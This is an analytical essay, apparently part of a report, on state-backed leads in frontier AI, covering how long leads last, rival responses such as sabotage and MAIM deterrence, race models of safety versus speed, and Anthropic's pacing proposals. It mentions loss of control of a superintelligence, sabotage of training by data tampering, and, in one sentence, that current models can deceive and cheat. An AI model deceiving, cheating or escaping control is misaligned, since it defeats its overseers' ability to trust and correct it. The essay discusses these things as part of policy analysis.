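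### Why some leads last longer

Three factors explain much of the difference between these leads. Knowledge that can be written down spreads faster than knowledge people have to learn by doing. A rival that needs special equipment has to buy, steal or build it. And if many people are working on the same problem, somebody will probably solve it independently.

| Technology | Can it be written down? | Equipment and practice needed | Who could find it alone? | Lead over first serious rival |
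|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | Completely | A computer | A few good mathematicians | 2 to 6 years |
| Atomic bomb | Mostly | Uranium, reactors and thousands of engineers | A few industrial states | 4 years |
| Spinning machines | Only in part | Skilled mechanics | Few people without experience | 19 years |
| Jet engines | Only in part | Precision tools and decades of testing | A handful of companies | About 30 years |
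| Frontier AI | Weights completely, methods mostly | Very large numbers of chips | Several companies in two countries | 4 to 8 months |

How hard a follower tries can matter as much as the technology. The atomic bomb needed far more equipment than a spinning mill, yet the American lead in the bomb was much shorter than Britain's lead in spinning. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and made the bomb a national priority, while the Americans of the 1770s had no comparable programme to build mills.

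### Where AI fits

AI weights resemble an encryption program more than an aircraft. A thief who took the F-22's software would still need an F-22, but stolen weights will run on any large enough set of suitable chips. The weights also contain the results of the developer's tacit knowledge, so the thief benefits from thousands of good decisions about data and training without having to understand any of them.

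AI also resembles cryptography in that several teams are looking for the same methods. These teams employ far more people than there were academic cryptographers in 1974, so a developer seems unlikely to keep a method secret for as long as IBM did.

Chips limit who can build frontier AI much as uranium limited who could build atomic bombs, and in some ways they are a stronger barrier. Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies in two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Making advanced chips also takes the kind of equipment and long practice whose lack has held back China's jet engines. But a government that can't make chips can still smuggle or rent them and use them for any purpose, whereas the Soviets couldn't rent a reactor in another country.

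Some of the skill in AI research is tacit too. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of "taste", the ability to tell which research ideas are worth pursuing. Students learn it by working with experienced researchers. But experience probably builds up faster in AI than in aviation, because an AI researcher can often test an idea in hours or days, while an engine designer may wait years to learn why a turbine blade failed. This may be why China is months behind in AI models but decades behind in engines.

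Spying would matter most if the next big advance in AI were a simple idea, like the design of the plutonium bomb, and less if progress came mainly from scaling up known methods.

A government that tries to keep tacit knowledge at home can drive it away. During the Cold War the US deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. Rules that shut foreign researchers out of the best American models risk driving their knowledge away too.

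These cases can't show how long a state-backed lead usually lasts, because they are all famous, and leads that stayed secret are missing from the record. If GCHQ hadn't disclosed its work in 1997, historians would still credit American academics with the first public-key methods. The length of a lead also depends on which follower it is measured against. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb four years after the United States did, but most countries still have none 81 years after the first test. An AI leader might likewise stay far ahead of most of the world while its closest rival remains only months behind.

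## How do rival states respond to a state-backed lead?

A rival state can subsidise its own developers, steal from the leader, restrict trade or try to stop the leader's work by force. China has so far used subsidies and trade restrictions, and the US also accuses it of theft, but there is no public evidence that either country has sabotaged the other's AI projects. The danger of an attack depends mainly on whether the rival thinks the lead could become decisive. Some steps a state takes to protect a lead make the rival more likely to think so.

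### Matching subsidies

In *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1985), the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer explained why a government might subsidise a firm that competes with a foreign one, and why both countries can lose if both governments do it.

Suppose that two firms, one in country A and one in country B, sell the same product in a third country. Each firm decides how much to make. The price minus the cost of making one unit is

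12 − Q

where Q is the firms' total output. Without subsidies, each firm makes 4 units. The margin on each unit is 12 − 8 = 4, so each firm earns 16.

If A's government pays its firm 3 per unit, the firm expands to 6 units. B's firm knows the extra output will push down the price, so it cuts back to 3 units. The margin falls to 3 per unit, but A's firm now earns 18, not counting the subsidy, while B's firm earns 9.

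B's government can subsidise too. If one government pays a subsidy of s per unit, the other's best reply is a subsidy of 3 − s/4. Both governments therefore end up paying 2.4 per unit, since 3 − 2.4/4 = 2.4. Each firm makes 4.8 units at a margin of 2.4.

| Who subsidises | A earns, net of subsidy | B earns, net of subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 16 |
| A only | 18 | 9 |
| Both | 11.5 | 11.5 |

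Both countries would be better off if neither paid a subsidy, but if only one government stopped, its country's earnings would fall further, to 10.2. Counting the subsidy, each firm takes in 23 instead of 16, so the firms may lobby to keep the subsidies even though these make their countries poorer.

The result of this trade model depends on how firms compete. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that if firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, a government may do better to tax its exporter. The model also assumes that each government cares only about its own country's income and that A's success can't threaten B's survival. But if a lead in AI has military value, a state may keep matching its rival's spending long after the subsidies have stopped paying for themselves.

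### The security dilemma

A state that arms itself for protection can frighten its neighbours into arming too, which leaves everyone less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

The same AI system can be used for defense or attack. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help its owner repair them or break into somebody else's computers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles. Two states may therefore disagree about which is stronger, and both may expect to win a war.

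Secrecy makes a leader's intentions harder to read. Withholding models, vetting staff and moving research into guarded sites are sensible precautions against theft, but a state preparing to dominate its rivals would do the same. Public releases give other countries a rough idea of how far ahead the leader is. Once the releases stop, those countries have to guess, and their military planners tend to prepare for the worst.

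Some advocates of an American lead have described it in alarming terms. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei presented this as a defence against authoritarian states, but a Chinese official could reasonably read it as a threat.

Neither the US nor China clearly behaves as if it were in an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the US to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They also doubt that the US has consistently acted as if it were racing, since it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. They worry that American talk of a race will persuade Beijing to start one. But China's public statements are weak evidence about any secret programme,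 which also gives American planners reason to assume the worst.

### Spying, trade restrictions and crash programmes

Spying can reassure a rival state as well as help it catch up. A government that feared the leader was three years ahead has less reason to do anything drastic if it learns the lead is only six months. But an agent who can report on a training method can usually steal it too. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that the line between monitoring and stealing is thin, and that failed spy missions nearly led to dangerous escalation during the Cold War.

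Katzke and Futerman think this creates a dilemma for the leader. If spies can get in, the rival keeps pace and the lead disappears, but if they can't, the rival may decide that only force will stop the leader. The dilemma is less severe while the rival still has other options. Even so, very good security carries a military risk, as well as costing money and slowing the leader down.

Restricting trade is one of those options. In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron. In December 2024, a day after the US added high-bandwidth memory to its chip controls, China banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In September 2025 the US extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. The next month China announced broad export controls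 on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, both governments suspended the September and October measures for a year. Retaliation can therefore win concessions, and a leader that depends on a rival's minerals risks losing access to them if it tightens its own controls.

Chip controls could also make a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in which former officials, academics and AI researchers played the American and Chinese governments. After the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that an invasion had become more likely. The moderator's judgement isn't evidence of what Beijing would do, but if China were already cut off from Taiwan's chip factories, it would lose less if a war destroyed them.

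A rival can also start a crash programme. Stalin did so two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, when he put the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a committee with first claim on the country's resources. China could order its developers to pool their staff and chips. ChinaTalk estimates that all the compute China uses, some of it rented abroad, is only a little more than twice that of Colossus 2, the largest American site. China could perhaps match one very large American training run, but only by taking chips from almost everything else.

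### Sabotage and preventive attack

States have sabotaged one another's weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These operations mostly just delayed the programmes. Norwegian commandos wrecked the plant that made heavy water for Germany in February 1943, but it was producing again within months. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran replaced them.

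An open attack on a major power seems less likely. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Both leading AI powers now have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless, especially while many politicians dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also doubt that an attack could reliably end a rival's programme.

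They think this restraint might fail if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis, the US accepted some risk of nuclear war to stop a shift in power that it considered intolerable. A state that expects to be defenceless within a year may likewise prefer to risk war now.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this danger into a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work.

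Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state makes a bid for superintelligence, other states have reason to stop it, because that state could use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. At present they could stop it, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are easy to find and hard to protect. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which they argue China would notice and try to stop.

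Sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival would start with spying and then covertly interfere with training, for example by tampering with the data so the model performs badly. It could then launch overt cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on the steps in advance, build data centres away from cities, and help one another tell a threatening project from an ordinary commercial service.

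**Detection.** Rival states' first difficulty is knowing when to act. AI Frontiers notes that spies can count chips and buildings but may miss a better algorithm, as many American officials did before DeepSeek's R1. Spies may also raise false alarms, for instance if they mistake a stock of chips meant for a national cloud service for evidence of a bid for dominance.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that an agency reviews 1,000 developments at foreign AI companies and that 10 of them are steps towards a bid for dominance. If it recognises 90% of the real steps and wrongly suspects 5% of the rest, about 50 of its 59 alarms will be false. These error rates may be optimistic, because a foreign spy agency would normally see much less than METR, which had inside access to Anthropic and still couldn't say with confidence how much AI had sped up research there.

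**Red lines.** *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, arguing that a missile launch is an unmistakable reason to retaliate, while AI advances in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies by proposing a specific line, the point at which AI does AI research fully autonomously. It adds that deterrence can work without exact lines. For example, the US has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold.

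Full autonomy is a clearer threshold than "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people). But developers are approaching it gradually, so an outsider would struggle to tell when the work no longer needed people to direct it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the step from full autonomy to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. If it took weeks, a rival would have to attack well before full autonomy to be safe.

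Wildeford and Delaney point out that a Chinese threat to sabotage an American project may not be believable. In 2018 the US said it might answer some very damaging non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons, so China would risk nuclear war by carrying out the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that better cyber defences could make covert sabotage impossible, which would leave only the threat of missiles.

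Michael Mazarr of RAND also thinks the analogy with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could survive a first strike and hit back, so neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on being able to strike first. Mazarr and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and doubted that the threat would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. If sabotage does no other harm, even a 10% chance of finishing makes it worth carrying on.

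Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states would have to spend heavily on protecting their projects, which would slow them down, and that threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push developers towards safer ones. They also think most of the critics' complaints apply to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that faulty intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any case. But a government that has publicly promised to sabotage certain projects may find it harder to wait for better evidence.

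Mazarr's alternative is for the US and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to protect their data centres and infrastructure so well that an attack wouldn't be worthwhile. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar case for resilience rather than trying to win or slow the race. The choice between resilience and MAIM depends partly on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many uneven steps over a long period, none of which would give one state complete dominance. If he is right, protecting data centres makes both sides calmer, but if a lead of a few months could suddenly become overwhelming, a rival would see the same protection as preparation for an unstoppable bid for dominance.

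### Is a state-run race self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to get it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

If both premises hold, a state that races faces three dangers. Rivals may attack before it finishes. If they don't, it may lose control of an AI assumed to be stronger than any army. If it keeps control, the few people who command the AI could overthrow the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

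Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. They give an example with these payoffs (their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which doesn't fit their argument):

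| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let q be the chance that China holds back. The US's expected payoff is 10q if it also holds back, and 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q if it races. Holding back is better if 10q > 1 + q, or q > 1/9. The US would need to be only about 11% sure that China will hold back, so even fairly poor inspections would be enough.

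This result depends heavily on the 2, the value of racing alone.

| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | No level is enough |

If racing alone is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a leader values a safe victory at 15 and a disaster, whether war or loss of control, at 0. Racing alone is worth less than 10 only if the leader thinks the chance of disaster is more than one in three. A president who is confident of controlling the AI, or who badly wants to dominate China, would race even if the rival were certain to hold back.

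Other models also depend on what leaders believe. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose at the same time between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. They tend to speed up if they think being first is worth more than the added risk. If they fear the risk more, they may still speed up, but an agreement between them becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single round between the US and China, in which each sabotages the other. Repeated rounds make the rivalry worse in Root's models, but shared dangers could create the conditions for cooperation.

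The first premise is doubtful because, as Wildeford and Delaney note, a rival could steal the AI or protect its nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate. If no AI can defeat nuclear deterrence, the argument for an all-out race fails, but so does much of the argument that such a race would provoke an attack. States could still compete for ordinary commercial and military advantages, and Katzke and Futerman don't oppose that competition.

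The second premise rules out an important case, in which China doesn't yet take superintelligence seriously and so has no reason to attack an American project. Katzke and Futerman reply that the US would then have no reason to race either. That is true if the US wants only to survive, but if it wants to dominate, or expects China to change its mind later, it might see China's inattention as an ideal opportunity to start.

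They are also too optimistic about inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, because it would need enormous data centres with few other uses. But in late 2026 the leading companies do their most advanced research with models like those they sell, often in data centres that also serve customers. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing, which could reveal commercial and military secrets. Even if the trap is imperfect, a government that believes the usual case for racing should expect its rivals to believe it too, and should take the danger of an attack into account before it starts racing.

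### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could offer its rival technology, rather than money, in return for not racing. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, includes a bargain of this kind. States without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and in return get help with civilian nuclear power, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines whether an AI leader could make a similar deal.

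In one model, a leader and a follower build up knowledge over time. Each advance brings some benefit, but some new technologies turn out to harm everyone. Whoever first reaches "transformative" AI wins a large prize, and the other side suffers a loss. The leader can share some of its discoveries if the follower agrees to stay out of the race for the most dangerous technologies.

Paying the follower regularly to wait would fail because the follower can foresee that the payments would stop. The leader would pull further ahead while the follower waited, and once the follower was too far behind to race, the leader would have no reason to keep paying. If the leader made a single large payment instead, the follower could take the money and race anyway.

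Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep the deal. Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can work even if neither side can fully check the other's actions.

If the prize for winning is large, the leader and follower can reach a deal only when the gap between them is moderate. A follower that is very close may prefer to compete for the prize, while one that is too far behind can't threaten the leader enough to get a deal. China's present lag might be short enough for a deal, but the model is too abstract to estimate the required gap in months.

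In one arrangement Stafford and Trager suggest, the leader hands over all its research up to a certain date. If the US shared everything more than six months old, it would give away little that Chinese developers couldn't soon work out themselves. But sharing would work against the purpose of US chip controls, and the US would need a way to confirm that China had stopped the dangerous work.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging but imperfect example. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and only nine have them. American alliances explain part of this, since countries under American protection have less need for a bomb. Civilian help can also contribute to weapons programs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Separating civilian from military help is even harder with AI, because a method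 that improves a medical model may improve a military one just as much.

Sharing safety methods carries less of this risk. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the US gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state benefits if its rival loses control of an AI, so a leader can share some safety research without asking for anything in return.

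### Alliances that hold or share a lead

A leader can also share its lead with friendly countries. American chip controls already depend on the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which could reasonably ask for access to the best models in return. The June 2026 order, which cut off allied customers along with everyone else, gave them reason to doubt that such access would last.

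Allies can lose such access quickly, as Britain did. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project under an agreement that Churchill and Roosevelt signed in 1943, but in 1946 Congress barred the US from sharing nuclear secrets even with allies. The ban led Britain to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, and did not delay the Soviet Union, the main US rival. The US and Britain resumed close cooperation in 1958.

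An alliance is stronger than any of its members, so a rival may find its lead more threatening than a single state's. But several governments would have to agree before using the lead aggressively, and a cautious member could object to skipping safety tests. These checks work only if the allies share control. If they merely buy access to models that Washington controls, Beijing has no reason to find the lead less threatening.

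The most ambitious plan is to include the rival too, in an international monopoly on advanced AI research. Rendall and colleagues mention proposals for this, modelled on the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, partly because the US would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. An AI leader would face the same objection if it asked others to stop first. Its rivals might also be months from catching up, and in that case would have less reason to accept a deal that kept them behind.

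## Does a longer lead make AI development safer?

A longer lead gives a developer more time for safety work, but the developer has to choose to use it that way. In the best-known model of AI races, safety depends on the lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a longer lead may not improve safety if it also makes rivals more hostile. In practice, leading developers have given up days or weeks for safety, and occasionally months. The secrecy that protects a lead also makes it harder for outsiders to check how the developer is using it.

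### What a leader could do with the time

Bostrom argues that some safety work may have to come last. If a method of controlling an AI depends on the details of that AI, nobody can finish the method until the AI is almost complete. In his example, designing, building and testing the controls takes six months after everything else works. A developer whose rival is two weeks behind would lose its lead by doing this work, possibly to a less careful developer.

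The danger grows with the number of rivals. Suppose each developer near the frontier independently has a 20% chance of being willing to go ahead without proper controls. With three such developers, the chance that at least one is willing is 49%, and with ten it is 89%. Bostrom argues that openness about algorithms and code would add to this danger, because more teams would be close to the frontier and all of them would have to agree to wait.

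A lead also lets a developer use a safer system even if it works less well. Bostrom imagines one that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe version. No AI company today has a long enough lead to do that. If algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, making up for a factor of 100 would take almost four and a half years. A four-month lead would make up for a system about 1.4 times slower. Bostrom adds that the leader might need to accept the slower system only until researchers found better controls or other developers agreed to the same limits.

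Bostrom is unconvinced by the argument that close races are safer because several equally capable AIs could keep each other in check. AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw, and having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any will act in people's interests.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the argument about slack. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is c − s, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

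A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower will therefore cut corners to win if

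s − Δ > (1 − e)s

or, rearranged, if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can choose safety of up to Δ/e without tempting the follower to overtake it. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Doubling the lead makes the race much safer, and so does halving the enmity between competitors, but doubling both leaves the race just as risky as before. State backing can easily raise both, because its money and protection extend the lead, and a rival country can see from them that it is now racing against a government.

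Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give both teams the same enmity, or dread of the other's victory, but in their calculation only the follower's enmity limits the leader's caution. An American developer could therefore gain some room for safety by convincing Chinese developers that they would share in the benefits if it won. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, which said it would stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

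Δ/e is also the best case for the leader's safety level. If the follower in the first row abandoned safety completely, the leader would have to cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.2 to stay ahead, even though the follower would gain nothing.

### What teams know about each other

The same model suggests that teams can be safer if they know less. Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) each have a capability between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely.

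| What each team knows | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race, and in this example the gamble isn't worth it. Teams that find out they are almost level drop nearly all their safety precautions. But knowing more doesn't always raise the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

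Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argue in a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the result also depends on two extreme assumptions. The first is that the team with even a tiny performance advantage is certain to win, and the second is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

To relax the first assumption, they make winning partly a matter of luck. A common formula for such contests gives a team's chance of winning as

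1/(1 + exp(−md))

where d is its advantage in performance and m measures how decisive that advantage is. With d = 0.1, the better team wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and almost always if m is 100. Armstrong's model is the extreme case, in which m is infinite.

When luck matters more in a race, cutting corners on safety does less to improve a team's chances of winning, so most teams choose more safety. Telling teams about each other's capabilities has two opposite effects. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut corners. Emery and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. In less decisive races, public knowledge of capabilities usually makes everyone safer.

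Races look more dangerous without the second assumption, when the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. The leader's caution then protects people less, because the follower usually takes more risks. Each team also has a reason to rely on the other's safety work instead of doing its own, much as countries rely on each other to cut carbon emissions. Even a leader that uses its entire lead for safety work can't remove the danger from a careless follower.

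Anthropic and OpenAI can see from public test scores that they are about level. In these models of AI races, knowing the gap between rivals does the most harm when the gap is small. The best American and Chinese AI systems are further apart, so knowing the gap might make that race less intense. But each government knows less about the gap if companies withhold their best systems.

### When rivals are far apart

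Armstrong's model assumes that a follower that can't win will give up. In *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004), the economist Johannes Hörner modeled two firms in an endless race, where a firm earns more while it is ahead. The firms can work hardest when they are far apart rather than when they are level.

A big enough lead makes the follower stop trying. A leader close to this point has an extra reason to push, because a little more progress would let it ease off. A follower near the same point may also make one last effort to stay in the race. If a developer expected its rival to give up at 12 months behind, a 10-month lead would make it want to speed up rather than pause.

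Firms in Hörner's model choose their effort but not their level of safety, so the model doesn't directly show that a long lead causes disasters. But extra effort leaves less time for testing. Emery and colleagues cite a 2021 study that does include the risk of disaster. It found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A plausible explanation is that a follower who dreads the leader's victory and can't catch up safely has nothing to lose by trying something reckless. This is worse for a state-backed leader than Armstrong's formula suggests, since a longer lead may increase the danger rather than just fail to reduce it.

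### Have leaders used their leads for safety?

The Manhattan Project had a very long lead by the end and didn't slow down. Emery and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay while scientists did more calculations. The calculations showed that ignition was improbable, though some scientists still worried until the first test. The American government was in a hurry partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. But Germany surrendered two months before that test, and the Soviet Union was four years away from its own bomb.

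AI developers have sometimes delayed releasing their models. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months on testing and safety work before releasing it. No competitor had a model as good during that time.

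OpenAI's testing became much shorter as its lead disappeared. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside testers had only days to examine new models, down from months. Bostrom's argument would lead us to expect this, but competition may not be the only cause. OpenAI was releasing models far more often by then, and said that automated tests had made testing more efficient.

Anthropic has since made its willingness to pause depend on its position in the race. Its original 2023 policy committed it to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. Under the new policy, according to TIME, Anthropic promised a delay only if its leaders thought both that it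 was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

This fits Bostrom's reasoning that only a developer with slack can stop without falling behind. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it meets either condition. While Anthropic and OpenAI are level, each can reasonably say that it isn't leading.

### Amodei's speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that all AI developers should slow down together. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares using them for this research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study these problems directly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach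 critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The September essay proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei notes that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
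3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while keeping export controls in place.

In November Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a possible law. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, and Amodei suggests doing this by having developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research.

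Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). Anthropic also delayed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. It moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to safety-related projects (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

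The delay does use time for safety, but it may not set Anthropic back much. Even six weeks without any progress would mean missing about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, at the usual pace of 14 points a year, and a model's score can shift by more than that after its release. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models while it waits. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to the headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

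The waiting period would also slow research less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how quickly AI might advance. A 60-day wait after every new AI model delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse. Forecasts of superintelligence are very uncertain, but this explanation doesn't depend on the date. If a developer finished a frontier model every three months, a 60-day wait would leave its researchers with the previous one for two-thirds of the time.

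Four months is well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is closer.

### How much time is there to spend?

Anthropic has no measurable lead over OpenAI, so it would fall behind if it alone paused for a year. American developers as a group are four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. They could all pause for 60 days and still be ahead, but they would lose their lead if they paused for a year, unless export controls made the gap much wider or China slowed down too. Amodei's aims of gaining an extra year or two and keeping the American lead are therefore hard to combine without the third step, global coordination.

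However, slowing down shrinks a leader's lead less than stopping does. In the Nelson and Phelps model of catching up, a follower that relies on copying the leader slows down when the leader does. Halving the frontier's growth therefore narrows the capability gap but slightly lengthens the time lag. If Chinese developers mostly imitate, American developers could return to their 2025 pace and keep about the same lead in months, with a smaller advantage in capability. If Chinese developers do more of their own research, slowing down will reduce the American lead more.

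A state, unlike a company, can require all its developers to slow down together, so that none loses its place to a domestic competitor. It can also protect them from antitrust charges for doing so. But it can't bind foreign developers, so a government that greatly fears a rival country may refuse to require a slowdown.

### Is the need to lead an excuse?

Anthropic argues that it should be near the front because a careful company can improve the whole industry. In what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", a company known for a good safety practice attracts staff and customers, and its competitors copy the practice to win them back. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and finds that those companies then become more interested in that practice.

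There is some evidence that AI companies follow a rival's example on safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access, OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to the same step. But Amodei admits that setting an example works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the entire field. It also works to some extent for a company that isn't first, which weakens it as a reason to be first.

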